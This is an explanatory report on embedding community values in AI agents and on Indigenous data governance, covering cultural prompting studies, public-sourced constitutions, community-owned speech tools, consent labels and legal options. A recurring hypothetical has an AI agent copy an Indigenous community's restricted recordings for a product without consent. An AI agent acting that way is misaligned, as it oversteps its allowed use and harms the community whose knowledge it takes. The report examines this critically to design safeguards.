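The developer should build the song rule and refuse the savings rule. This holds even if the council adopted the savings rule properly and most women supported it in a poll, because women who support it can give up control of their own accounts but not of other women's. The agent could accommodate them by letting any member, man or woman, require a second person's approval for their own withdrawals and cancel that requirement at any time. Since a husband could pressure his wife into requesting this, a staff member should first speak to her alone.

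## Building community values into models and agents

Once the mountain community and the developer agree on the song rule, the developer still has to get the agent to follow it. A company can tell a finished model which culture its answers are for, train a model on principles that members of the public chose, or design a system with people who work in the community. A community can also own the system. The community's control generally increases in that order, and so does the work.

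### Telling a model which culture to answer for

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), a well-known early test, compared the answers of five OpenAI models with national survey results. All five models gave answers that resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the three newest models closer to that country's answers in 71 to 81 percent of cases.

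Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found that the wording of the prompt matters a great deal. They gave four newer models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for 13 countries. For each prompt, they measured the gap between the model's answers and those of people in the country, and compared it with the gap under a plain English prompt. The table converts their averages into the share of the plain English gap that each prompt closed. A negative figure means the gap widened.

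| What the prompt did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the country's language without naming the country | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| Said that the user was from the country | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| Told the model to answer as a person from the country | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| Asked what a person from the country would answer | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

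Even the best prompt closed only about a fifth of the gap. Part of the gap can never close, because a model gives one answer to questions that people within a country disagree on.

The second row is the most relevant to AI agents, since an agent often has the user's location from her account. That information made almost no difference in GPT-5.4, although the model was much better at predicting what people in the country would say. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes a similar problem.

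Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest gains on religion, gender roles and work, and much smaller ones on democracy and trust in institutions. A model may do well on the first three topics partly because they feature in familiar stereotypes. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier test in which cultural prompts and translation helped only a little and often added stereotypes.

The measurements are also noisy. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten survey questions many times, changing the random seed or the wording of the prompt, and compared the resulting variation with the differences between models. This variation was larger than the differences between models in 49 of 117 usable combinations of model and question. A change of tone alone moved one model about as far on a map of world values as real countries are from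 each other.

The general Western lean still appeared, since all ten models that could be placed on the map, including four Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half. But a claim that one model is slightly closer to Japan than another would need much better evidence.

A 2026 student project offers weak evidence on prompting models with Ubuntu. Four models' answers to five moral dilemmas used individualist reasoning until the prompt named Ubuntu. Two of the models then scored 56 and 57 out of 70 for Ubuntu reasoning, and the other two scored 32 each. Five dilemmas are too few to rank models, and a prompt that only names Ubuntu leaves open whether the model should follow Metz's or van Norren's interpretation.

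Engineers can also change the model itself. *Steering* means adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that values are entangled inside models, so steering one can change others. For example, making an agent more deferential to elders might also make it more religious. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, because prompts had not removed the Western default.

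All these methods give a community little control. Whoever writes the prompt can delete it, and the usual target is a national survey in which a small people hardly appears. A cultural prompt could even have made the cream seller's agent worse. If she had told it to write as a member of the elders' people, it would have used their recordings and also claimed to speak for them.

### Training on principles the public chose

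Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model first revises its own answers to fit the principles and learns from the revisions. It then learns from an AI system's judgements of which answers fit the principles better. People can read and criticise such a list more easily than thousands of individual ratings of answers.

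Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked members of the public to propose rules for an AI model and vote on them. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. Participants cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 proposed rules remained.

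Software then sorted the participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted, and found two. The researchers ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in all the groups:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and 90 percent of the majority but only 10 percent of the minority agree with a rule. Overall support is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, so the rule would easily win an ordinary vote. But its score, which multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, is only 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent.

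Huang and colleagues added the highest-scoring statements until their constitution had as many ideas as Anthropic's own, which made 0.723 the lowest score included. They had no theoretical reason for this cutoff. Since no group's agreement rate can exceed 1, a statement's score cannot exceed the rate in the least favourable group, so any group in which fewer than 72.3 percent agreed could keep a rule out.

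But this veto applies only to rules that people propose adding. Suppose 95 percent of the minority want a rule against repeating ceremonial songs, while 30 percent of the majority agree and most of the others answer "unsure". The score is 0.285, so the rule fails, and a model that already repeats such songs will probably keep doing so.

The groups were also clusters of people who voted similarly, not cultural communities. The software would probably put members of a small people into larger groups, where their votes would make little difference. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This description is a little harsh because the score protects any minority that the software detects, but it is fair for a people too small to form a cluster.

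Giving every people its own group would also make it harder for rules to pass. If five groups each agreed with a rule at a rate of 90 percent, the score would be 0.59, below the cut-off. With 50 groups, hardly any rule would pass.

The model trained on the public's list did about as well in mathematics and language as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet checked this for each principle.

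Companies have continued to consult the public, but they keep the final decision. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom had to be able to read English, ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

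Anthropic's talks with religious and cross-cultural groups are also advisory. The company says it does not want to align its models with any single tradition. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude, so a council that disagreed with a passage could ask for a change but not make one.

### Designing with local practitioners

VetBot, an Indian chatbot that answers questions about farm animals, recommended treatments for goats when people asked about lambs. The Tamil term for lamb, *semmari aadu*, contains the word for goat. Experts who worked on the project caught the mistake, which a test in English would have missed.

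In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied VetBot and seven other non-profit systems, which together cover seven countries and 18 languages. In June and July 2025, they interviewed ten developers and seven experts in farming, health, education and law. They drew twelve guidelines from the interviews.

| Guideline, in short | Example |
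|---|---|
| 1. Make local experts equal partners throughout | Experts and developers kept interpreting local usage together after launch |
| 2. Budget for gaps in language and culture | Teams compiled dialect vocabularies and had people check translations |
| 3. Use a dominant language if the local one has no support | FarmerChat added Bhojpuri terms to its Hindi service |
| 4. Plan for too much trust as well as too little | Court translations warn that they have no legal standing |
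| 5. Fit institutions' rules and routines | Teachers used a lesson planner once its plans matched the state's format |
| 6. Strengthen existing staff, and don't expect AI to replace missing ones | CataractBot built on doctors' existing WhatsApp groups |
| 7. Secure money and people for upkeep | Experts have to keep updating the knowledge bases |
| 8. Try prompts and glossaries before retraining a model | Two projects retrained models only when simpler methods fell short |
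| 9. Make parts easy to replace | Commercial models overtook a health service's own Swahili model |
| 10. Start small | Early use showed that FarmerChat confused similar-sounding words |
| 11. Test under local conditions | FarmerChat made its own reference transcripts of farming terms |
| 12. Combine simple filters, large models and people | A filter sends high-risk health questions to a help desk |

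Varuvel Dennison and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is good advice for any software project. The most useful evidence is about how much human work these systems need. For one lesson planner, teachers had to review about 800 plans for each of six grades, or about 4,800 plans, in every Indian state that used it, and they have to repeat the review whenever the curriculum changes. PROMPTS, which serves mothers in three African countries, gets nearly 12,000 questions a day. Its AI safely handles about 80 percent of them, which leaves roughly 2,400 for people.

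Local practitioners have real influence over such systems, but communities do not necessarily control them. FarmerChat's advice has to match government recommendations, so farmers who distrusted an official pesticide rule could not simply replace it with their own. The study did not interview the farmers, patients and pupils who use the systems, and two of its four authors had worked on three of the systems. The systems mostly answer questions, transcribe or translate, so the guidelines barely cover software that spends money or acts on someone's behalf.

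### Systems that communities own

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that refused to sell its language recordings, belongs collectively to five iwi in the far north of New Zealand, according to RNZ. It has built its own speech technology with recordings people gave for that purpose. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases aloud, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Their recordings provided more than 300 hours of speech for training.

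Te Hiku then made an automatic transcription tool, Kaituhi, and a synthetic Māori voice. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Te Hiku's next project, Papa Reo, as a platform that smaller Indigenous communities can use to build their own tools.

Under Te Hiku's guardianship licence, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, outsiders may receive access if their intentions fit with tikanga and Māori values. An ordinary software licence mainly sets conditions on how people use the software, but this one also lets the guardian consider why they want it. Kaituhi's licence, from Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika (Te Hiku Media's formal name), leaves guardianship of processed data with whoever submitted it. According to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the licence covers all partnerships with outside organisations.

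A company that wants to connect an agent to Papa Reo can explain its purpose once and wait for an answer. The licence is much less useful when an agent finds a copied recording in the middle of a task, because Te Hiku would have to discover the use and then enforce the licence.

Ownership also costs money. The New Zealand government awarded Papa Reo NZ$13 million, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*, and RNZ reports that the funding runs for seven years from 2020. Te Hiku can refuse a technology company's offer more easily while that money lasts.

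One community-owned system can't represent every Māori community. A voice model trained in the far north could teach children elsewhere a northern way of speaking. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* describes a separate model for the Waikato-Maniapoto region. Te Taka Keegan and his colleagues trained it on thousands of sentences read by a local expert in the Māori language. Keegan did not release the model publicly, and he began talks with three iwi about them becoming its guardians.

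There is much less evidence about the AI project of the Tsleil-Waututh Nation, a First Nation in British Columbia. ITU's listing for a 10 July conference session, *Sovereign Health Systems and the Collective Privacy Gap* (2026), refers to the "world's first Indigenous-sovereign AI health initiative" and names the Nation and the physics laboratory CERN. The listing does not explain who holds the data or what the AI does, so the project can't yet serve as a model for others.

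Tanya Ruka, an artist and designer of the Ngāpuhi iwi, is developing Agentic Indigenous Relational Intelligence (AIRI) for her doctorate. Ruka explains in *Rorohiko* that she wants whakapapa and other Māori relational principles to shape how an AI system learns and how people interpret it. She plans public AI tools and a virtual-reality installation about the world of bats. The prototypes could show whether an agent built on these principles behaves differently from one that only has them in its prompt. AIRI is still a research project, and no community relies on it yet.

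### What agents would need before they act

None of these systems would have stopped the cream seller's agent, which ran on a general-purpose model and used her university login. The recordings would have needed rules that software could read, and the agent would have needed to obey them.

Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels are the closest existing tool. Local Contexts, a non-profit that works with Indigenous communities, provides the labels, and each community chooses which ones to use and adapts the wording. Communities can use the labels to ask people to credit them, avoid commercial use, or respect a restriction by season or gender. Archives and museums already display TK Labels beside their records. The community could have put a non-commercial label on the elders' recordings to tell the agent not to use them for a product.

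However, a TK Label is not a contract, and an agent can ignore or lose it. Digital.govt.nz describes a government lab's plan to write licence terms into images, reports and videos so that nobody loses them by accident. An agent that transcribed only the speech in a video could still omit the terms, so developers would have to make it attach them to every transcript, summary and translation it produced.

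Machine-readable consent would go further than a label by recording who agreed to which use and until when. A council might allow agents to search its recordings until June but forbid them to copy or publish anything. Written contracts can already include such terms. Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template*, for example, treats mapped and cultural data as the exclusive intellectual property of the Māori people concerned. Taiuru has proposed five standard licences based on Te Hiku's, which could make the terms easier to turn into fixed codes.

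An agent would also have to verify that the right body gave consent, because anyone can write "the council agrees" on a web page. A community could sign its consent records digitally and publish the key in a place that agents are built to trust. The community would also need a way to cancel a record immediately if it made a mistake.

Developers then have to decide when an agent should stop and ask. Anthropic has tried a related idea from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, giving Claude a tool that returns a brief reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude often used the tool just before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

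A developer could build a similar tool that returned a community's rules instead. But the agent would have to recognise when it needed them, and the cream seller's agent treated copying the recordings as a routine step. It would be safer to have the agent stop automatically before it copied material with a restrictive label, published anything based on that material, or ordered a plant named in it.

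Stopping to ask only helps if somebody answers, and a community's language office may be as overstretched as the guardians of whakapapa. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues found a similar problem with ASHABot, which supports health workers in India. When ASHABot could not answer a question, it asked local experts, who often replied too late to help the patient.

A language office could reduce requests by publishing standing answers for common uses. The agent should treat silence as a refusal and finish what it can without the material. The cream seller would then get a product based on some other ingredient, and the office's address in case she wanted to ask.

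The last requirement is a log that the community can inspect. Developers already keep logs to find faults, but these are long and technical, and they belong to the operator. A community would need a short list of which recordings an agent opened, what it copied, where it sent the results and who is responsible for it. The log should identify a restricted recording by its archive number, without quoting what is said in it. It should also show only the part of the task that used the community's material, because the rest might reveal a user's illness or business plans.

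| Tool | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Written agreements and guardianship licences | In use |
| TK Labels | In use in archives and museums, but agents do not have to follow them |
| Signed consent records that agents must check | Proposed |
| Stopping to ask | Some agents ask their users; asking a community's office is a proposal |
| Logs written for communities | Proposed |

### Whether writing a practice down freezes it

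Many people would object that a practice stops being a living tradition once engineers encode it. An elder can tell one child a story and ask another to wait a year, but a file keeps its original wording. An agent may also repeat that wording to thousands of people, until young members of the community know it better than their grandmothers' versions.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, offer a partial answer. They wrote it for national AI models, with Denmark as their example, but a smaller community could use it too. Each provision in the constitution has one of three marks:

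- *settled*, if discussion has produced agreement
- *contested*, if a group still disagrees in good faith after an informed discussion
- *underdetermined*, if the drafters deliberately leave the matter for later

A contested provision includes both the main wording and the minority's, gives them equal standing, and records who holds each view and why. The same body drafts both so that the minority does not end up with the worse text. That body reviews contested provisions regularly, and a minority wording can become the main one.

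Suppose the elders agree that outsiders may not sell the plant remedy. Two families think outsiders may learn the plant's name only in person, while the others don't mind if it appears online. The council could mark the ban on sales as settled and the rule about the name as contested. Beltoft and colleagues leave how a model handles a contested rule to be decided in each deployment. An agent with a web connection should probably follow the stricter version, because the families can release the name later but can't withdraw it once it's online.

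Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a computer simulation. A committee of 50 ruled on proposals from 1,000 citizens. Half the committee members were developers, whom the simulation assumed to be honest. The process held up until more than 55 percent of the citizens were trying to insert harmful rules. When at least 75 percent were doing so, the outcome depended heavily on the developers' share of the seats. Developers kept nearly all harmful rules out when they held three quarters of the seats, but when they held a quarter or none, the typical constitution consisted almost entirely of harmful rules.

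A First Nation would have good reason to reject a safeguard that gives outsiders most of the votes. It could reserve seats for people its members trust, though nobody can guarantee they will be honest. It would also need enough staff, because even when everyone in the simulation acted in good faith, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end.

The objection is strongest when developers train a community's rules into a model, because the rules stay until someone retrains it. Rules that may change should be in a dated file that the agent checks every time, with an expiry date and a way for an authorised person to overrule it. Training can still teach the agent to check the file and to stop when it finds no answer.

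Some practices should not go into the file. For example, if the right moment to tell a story depends on who is present, the file should name only the person to ask.

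## Giving communities a say in AI law and institutions

A developer who builds an AI agent to check a community's file before it acts can remove that check in the next version. Many communities therefore want a say in the laws and institutions that govern AI, as well as in the software.

In a hypothetical case, a regional environment ministry wants an AI agent to handle land and water permits. The agent would read each application, check it against the land register and grant the routine ones. A people of 6,000 lives along a river in the region and grazes animals on pasture that its families hold in common. The register lists only individuals, companies and the state as landholders, so the agent would treat the pasture as unused public land and approve a gravel pit there.

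In a similar case in India that did not involve AI agents, a programme to digitise land records dispossessed Adivasi (Indigenous) communities because it did not account for collective ownership. This is according to *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025) by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council.

The table orders seven options by how much power they would give the river people. The planner Sherry Arnstein drew up a well-known ranking of this kind in 1969, a ladder with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top.

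| Option | What the river people could do about the permit agent | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Comment on the ministry's plan | The ministry |
| Seat on an advisory body | Argue about the plan while officials are still writing it | The ministry |
| Impact assessment | Get the gap in the register on record before launch | The ministry, unless a court finds that it skipped a step |
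| Procurement condition | Have the supplier's contract forbid any reuse of their maps | The ministry, as the customer |
| Co-governance | Vote on which permits the agent may grant | A joint board |
| Consent as a veto | Keep the agent off their territory | The people, unless the law allows an override |
| Their own law | Write the permit rules and run their own agent | The people, as far as their jurisdiction reaches |

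### Consultation and advisory seats

At the Expert Mechanism's panel on AI in July 2026, Mexico's delegate said the government plans to consult 16,728 communities on a draft law on Indigenous rights, according to the United Nations' automated transcript. The draft covers community-run telecommunications and training in AI, among other things. The communities could comment on it, but the legislature would still decide what to keep.

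Canada's government moved much faster. In October 2025, it gave the public 30 days to comment on the national AI strategy that it published the following June. A First Nation whose council meets once a month would have had one meeting to agree on a position. The government also appointed a task force of experts, but the chiefs noted in their resolution that the Assembly of First Nations had no seat on it. Natiea Vinson, who heads the First Nations Technology Council in British Columbia, was a member. She could raise First Nations' concerns, but the chiefs couldn't instruct or replace her.

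Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, spoke at the Indigenous AI Gathering in July 2026 at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Nichols reports that Solomon acknowledged that the federal government's use of data has left "scar tissue" between it and Indigenous communities. Mick Elliott, a doctoral candidate and Mila fellow, gave Solomon braided sweetgrass, a sacred herb, and told him it came with a "great weight and responsibility".

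Krystal Tsosie, a geneticist from the Navajo Nation, was more specific at the same event. She said companies often use Indigenous data to develop treatments that the communities then can't afford. She wants communities to set the research questions and to keep samples and data on their ancestral lands. Unlike Solomon's remark, which may help to repair relations, these conditions would give communities decisions to make.

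Consultation and advisory seats both fail because neither requires the ministry to act on the advice it receives. The river people could tell the ministry about their pasture, and it could launch the agent anyway. If the ministry had to publish its reasons for rejecting advice, doing so would be more embarrassing but still legal.

### Impact assessments and procurement conditions

Impact assessments, which require an agency to look for harm before it uses a system, are central to the New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026). The state-funded but independent commission treats AI as infrastructure that needs long-term planning and public accountability, like roads or water pipes.

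The commission's two main recommendations to the government in August 2026 were a national strategy for digital infrastructure and a national method for assessing and reducing the risks of AI. Both would be based on human rights and Te Tiriti o Waitangi. The commission wants the risk assessments to cover companies as well as public agencies, and officials to develop the method in partnership with Māori.

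The commission also calls for a public register of government algorithms, a system for reporting harm, and complaints procedures open to groups as well as individuals. Group complaints would matter in the river valley, where one herder who lost a corner of the pasture might not think it worth complaining, even though the people as a whole would have lost a grazing route.

The government has shown little sign of moving in this direction. Its July 2025 AI strategy takes a light-touch approach that relies on existing laws, and Taiuru has noted that the strategy does not mention Te Tiriti. At the July 2026 panel, New Zealand's delegate spoke about growth in the Māori economy and a Māori-led company that sells AI software to clinics, but did not mention consent or data sovereignty.

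*Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* (West, 2025) describes how researchers turned Te Kāhui Raraunga's model for governing Māori data into an audit tool with 24 criteria. They applied it to the New Zealand government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app, which met 7 criteria, partly met 8 and failed 9.

The government launched the app in 2020, but the audit appeared in 2024, too late to change how the app handled people's data during the pandemic. An earlier audit might not have changed much either, because nothing required the government to act on a poor score. An assessment is effective only if a bad result delays the launch and someone from the community helps decide what counts as bad. Without that help, an assessor from the capital might not think to ask, for example, who grazes animals on "vacant" land.

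The government can use its position as a customer by setting procurement conditions. The Human Rights Commission wants agencies to require assessments based on human rights and Te Tiriti when they buy digital systems. A contract can also include terms that a general principle can't, such as a payment for each day that a supplier keeps data it should have deleted.

Existing procurement rules for Indigenous peoples often concern who gets the money. Canada, for example, aims to award at least 5 percent of the value of federal contracts to Indigenous businesses. First Nations leaders have complained that some of these businesses are fronts for other companies. Even a genuine Indigenous supplier could sell the ministry an agent with the same gap in its land register. The river people are also not a party to the contract, so it protects them only while the ministry chooses to enforce it.

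### Co-governance in New Zealand

Under co-governance, a community's representatives make decisions jointly with the state. The closest example for data is the 2019 Mana Ōrite Agreement between Te Kāhui Raraunga and Stats NZ, which led to the model the auditors used.

But the agreement covers only one agency, and the model guides the others without binding them. West finds that public bodies adopt Māori frameworks voluntarily, that accountability is weak and skills are uneven, and that long-term investment is needed. As a result, she writes, institutions treat commitments to Māori data sovereignty as "optional or aspirational". Te Kāhui Raraunga told the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples much the same, and Taiuru's finding of low uptake among public bodies also supports her. West reviewed frameworks and tools, so her work is better evidence of how little force they have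 than of what would happen if agencies had to follow them.

New Zealand has a stronger arrangement for a river. Under a 2010 law, iwi appoint five of the Waikato River Authority's ten members and ministers appoint the rest. The authority's vision for the river overrides conflicting parts of regional plans. A similar board for the permit agent could let the agent approve repairs to a jetty but not a gravel pit. Because each side would appoint half the members, the board could deadlock. If the agent kept working until the board agreed to stop it, a deadlock would favour the ministry, so the law should keep the agent switched off until the board approves it.

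Courts can also give Māori claims some force. In her foreword to the commission's work, Dayle Takitimu, its Indigenous rights governance partner, cites the High Court case *Te Pou Matakana Limited v Attorney-General*. In 2021, a Māori health agency wanted to reach unvaccinated Māori, but the Ministry of Health refused to share their details. The court twice told the ministry to reconsider. Takitimu concludes from the case that officials who use a legal power affecting Māori interests must follow Te Tiriti, even if the law does not mention it. This duty could cover a ministry's decision to use an AI agent. However, a hapū would have to notice the decision, pay lawyers and wait for a judgment, and by then the agent might have handled thousands of files.

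### Consent as a veto

A people with a right of consent can stop a project, whatever the arguments for it. Since 1976, for example, Australian law has let the traditional Aboriginal owners of land in the Northern Territory refuse a company's request to explore it for minerals. A refusal normally lasts five years, although the federal government can override it in the national interest. No country seems to have given a people the same power over an AI system.

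Mexico and Australia both endorsed the principle at the July panel, and the European Union backed free, prior and informed consent and Indigenous data governance in its *19th Session* (2026) statement. None of the three described a law under which a people could switch off an AI system.

In its *EMRIP19* (2026) statement, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus rejects the idea that people can consent by clicking a box or accepting terms that many may not read or understand. It wants decisions to follow customary law and a people's own collective procedures. The ministry therefore couldn't get the river people's consent through a button in the permit app, even if all 6,000 of them pressed it.

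The International Indian Treaty Council, an Indigenous organisation, told the panel that Alberta's government would work with Meta on an AI data centre near Edmonton. The council said that the centre would use more than seven billion litres of water a year and that the treaty nations it would affect had not consented to it. The council supports Indigenous peoples who want a moratorium on new data centres until governments have dealt with the dangers to health and land.

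A veto works better against a data centre than against a model, because a nation can refuse a data centre before construction starts but may learn only years later that a company trained a model on its language. But a company that is refused can move a few kilometres to a neighbour's land and take water from the same river. Every nation that depends on the water should have to agree to such a project, though one nation could then block jobs that the others want.

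### Tribal digital sovereignty in the United States

The United States recognises 575 tribal nations, each with its own government that can make law without waiting for a ministry's proposal. Gray, Satterfield and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the next digital divide*, define tribal digital sovereignty as a tribe's authority to control its whole digital ecosystem, including networks, radio spectrum and software as well as data. Traci Morris, a co-author, has led the Center for Tribal Digital Sovereignty, which Arizona State University and the National Congress of American Indians launched in 2024 to help tribes exercise this authority.

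The Cherokee Nation has gone furthest among their examples. It set up a task force, which chose three values to guide the use of AI:

- resourcefulness, since the tribe is used to doing more with less
- protection
- outreach and engagement, which means introducing AI gradually and with clear instruction

The tribe then adopted an acceptable use policy for AI. Its leaders resolved not to use AI purely to save money or to hand people's work to machines. They have also built a legal agent on Microsoft's Copilot that brings together tribal court decisions and chiefs' executive orders. The policy governs the tribe's own staff, so it resembles a company's internal rules. Gray and colleagues suggest that tribes also pass laws on how outsiders may use AI and which data is off limits.

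Such laws are hard to enforce beyond a reservation. In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that tribes generally have no civil authority over nonmembers, except those who enter into agreements with the tribe or whose conduct threatens its government, economy, health or welfare. A company that signs a contract with the Cherokee Nation has accepted its rules, but a company in California could copy Cherokee recordings from a university's website without signing anything or entering tribal land.

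Gray and colleagues therefore also rely on the federal trust responsibility, the government's duty to protect tribal lands, resources and self-government. They argue that this duty requires agencies to hold formal consultations when their AI systems use sensitive tribal data. They call the duty legally enforceable, but it is narrower than that suggests. In 2023, the Supreme Court decided that an 1868 treaty setting aside a desert homeland for the Navajo Nation did not oblige the government to take active steps to secure water for the tribe. Given that ruling, a tribe can't count on a court to find an unwritten duty about AI.

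Tribes also have reason to doubt that federal agencies will protect their data. Gray and colleagues recall that tribes gave the Treasury sensitive information to get COVID-19 relief money, and that this information leaked to other agencies.

### What international bodies have asked for

The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues advises the UN's Economic and Social Council. Governments nominate half of the Forum's 16 members, and Indigenous organisations propose the others. In its one paragraph on AI, the Forum's *Draft report* (2025) recommends that UN entities working on AI ensure the "meaningful inclusion of Indigenous Peoples" in their processes. The Forum offers to help these entities find experts. It asks nothing of companies or national governments in that paragraph.

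The Forum widened the request in 2026, at a session that more than 1,000 people attended. According to IITC (2026), it urged governments and all other stakeholders to include a dedicated section on Indigenous peoples in every AI framework. Compliance would be easy to check, but a short section copied from another framework would also meet the request.

In its more demanding advice from 2025, the Expert Mechanism calls on states to protect Indigenous data sovereignty through specific laws, and on states and international organisations to hold AI companies accountable when they violate intellectual property rights. Like the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, it wants states and companies to put each people's own data rules ahead of CARE. But the advice is not binding. The September 2026 call for Indigenous authority over AI systems, summarised in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (Park,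 2026), has even less force. It is an opinion piece by two United Nations University researchers in the magazine *UN Chronicle*, and no UN body has adopted it.

At the panel, the historian Noelani Arista said that non-profit groups in North America have written several standards for Indigenous data and that governments apply some of them internally, but that neither Canada nor the United States has a central, legally binding framework. She added that people who use the term "data sovereignty" often disagree about what it means.

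The chiefs object that the main binding text on AI leaves them out. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It has articles on children and disabled people but none on Indigenous peoples, even though the Sámi, an Indigenous people, live in three of the Council's member states, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The convention protects everyone's human rights and calls for public consultation, which helps a Cree woman if an algorithm wrongly refuses her a benefit. But her Nation can't use it to refuse the algorithm, because it has no rule on collective consent.

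States can agree on something more specific, as the World Intellectual Property Organization's members did in May 2024 when they adopted a treaty on patents. If an invention is based on traditional knowledge associated with genetic resources, such as plants, the patent applicant must disclose which people provided the knowledge, or its source. The cream seller would have had to name the elders' people if she had tried to patent a cream based on their remedy. She would not have had to share the profits, because the treaty has no rule on that yet. The treaty also would not have stopped her from selling the cream without a patent.

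### Adding values to general law or returning authority

Some reformers want lawmakers to write communities' values into laws that apply to everyone, while others want governments to return decisions to the peoples who used to make them. Both views appear in the New Zealand commission's two forewords. Chief Commissioner Stephen Rainbow presents Te Tiriti as part of the country's human rights framework, which guides innovation for the good of all. Takitimu's foreword starts from the Waitangi Tribunal's 2014 finding that the chiefs who signed Te Tiriti did not cede their sovereignty.

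The two views can lead to different decisions. If Te Tiriti is one part of a wider framework, a minister may weigh Māori objections to an AI system against its benefits to other people. But if the chiefs kept their authority, the minister needs an agreement with Māori on matters within that authority, however large the benefits.

One argument for general law is that it applies widely. It protects a Māori woman in Auckland who doesn't know her iwi (tribe), and it binds companies that know nothing about iwi. It can also help people whose traditions have no governing institution. Ubuntu, for example, has no institution to which a parliament could give authority, but a parliament could still require a bank's AI agent to consider Ubuntu's concern for relationships.

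Supporters of returning authority to communities can answer that a general law leaves officials to interpret other people's values. A statute might tell the environment ministry to "respect communal land", and an official might decide that a 50-metre strip around the gravel pit meets that requirement. The next parliament could also delete the phrase. At the panel, Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway asked for real influence over how others collect and use Sámi data, which she regards as an extension of self-determination.

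Canada has combined the two approaches in child welfare. Under a 2019 federal law, an Indigenous governing body can pass its own child welfare law, which then has the force of federal law and overrides conflicting provincial rules. The Supreme Court upheld the federal law in 2024. A similar law on data could let a First Nation register its rules and require companies anywhere in Canada to follow them. In the United States, a tribe might be unable to enforce such rules outside its reservation.

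This seems the best option for peoples with working institutions, at least for decisions about their own land, records and knowledge. General law would still have to set limits, so that no council could use its data law to read a member's medical file. General law would also be the main protection for everyone whose community has no such institution.

### Cost and delay

Ministries and companies often object that shared decisions cost too much. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that it is expensive for a tribe to build and maintain a secure model trained only on its own data, and that servers on tribal land need a large initial investment. Renting cloud space from a company is usually cheaper but gives the tribe less control.

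Reviewing an agent is hardest for small communities. The Cherokee Nation has 59 information technology staff for more than 450,000 citizens. At the same ratio, a tribe of 900 would have about an eighth of one employee. Gray and colleagues suggest that tribes form a consortium to negotiate with AI companies together, which could also spread the cost of lawyers and engineers. Since the ministry or company benefits from the agent, it should pay for at least part of the review. The money should go into a fund that the community controls, because a reviewer who depends on the ministry for the next payment may hesitate to reject the agent.

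Delay is a stronger objection when people are waiting for something. Suppose the permit agent would cut the average wait from six weeks to one day, and talks with the river people take five months. A family that needs a permit to repair its well would have good reason to complain. But the ministry could ask the river people to approve the agent for well-repair permits first, and have its staff handle permits for quarries and common pasture until the talks end. In an emergency such as a pandemic, it could start at once with an authorisation that expires after 60 days unless the river people renew it.

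### Rules that differ across borders

The Sámi live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and their reindeer cross national borders. An agent that tracks a herd for a Norwegian herder may have to follow another country's data law once the herd crosses a border. In 2024, the Saami Council adopted principles for Sámi ownership of data and access to it, based on the CARE principles. They give people on each side of a border the same starting point, although the states' laws still differ. Storslett asked that European rules protect Indigenous rights without becoming "restrictive barriers" for Sámi institutions that want to build their own tools.

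It can also be hard to know whom a rule covers. Norway does not break its official statistics down by ethnicity, partly because people have misused such data, so a developer could not use them to work out how many Sámi an agent affects. A database that identified Sámi people might be more dangerous than the agent, so the developer would do better to ask the Sámi Parliament.

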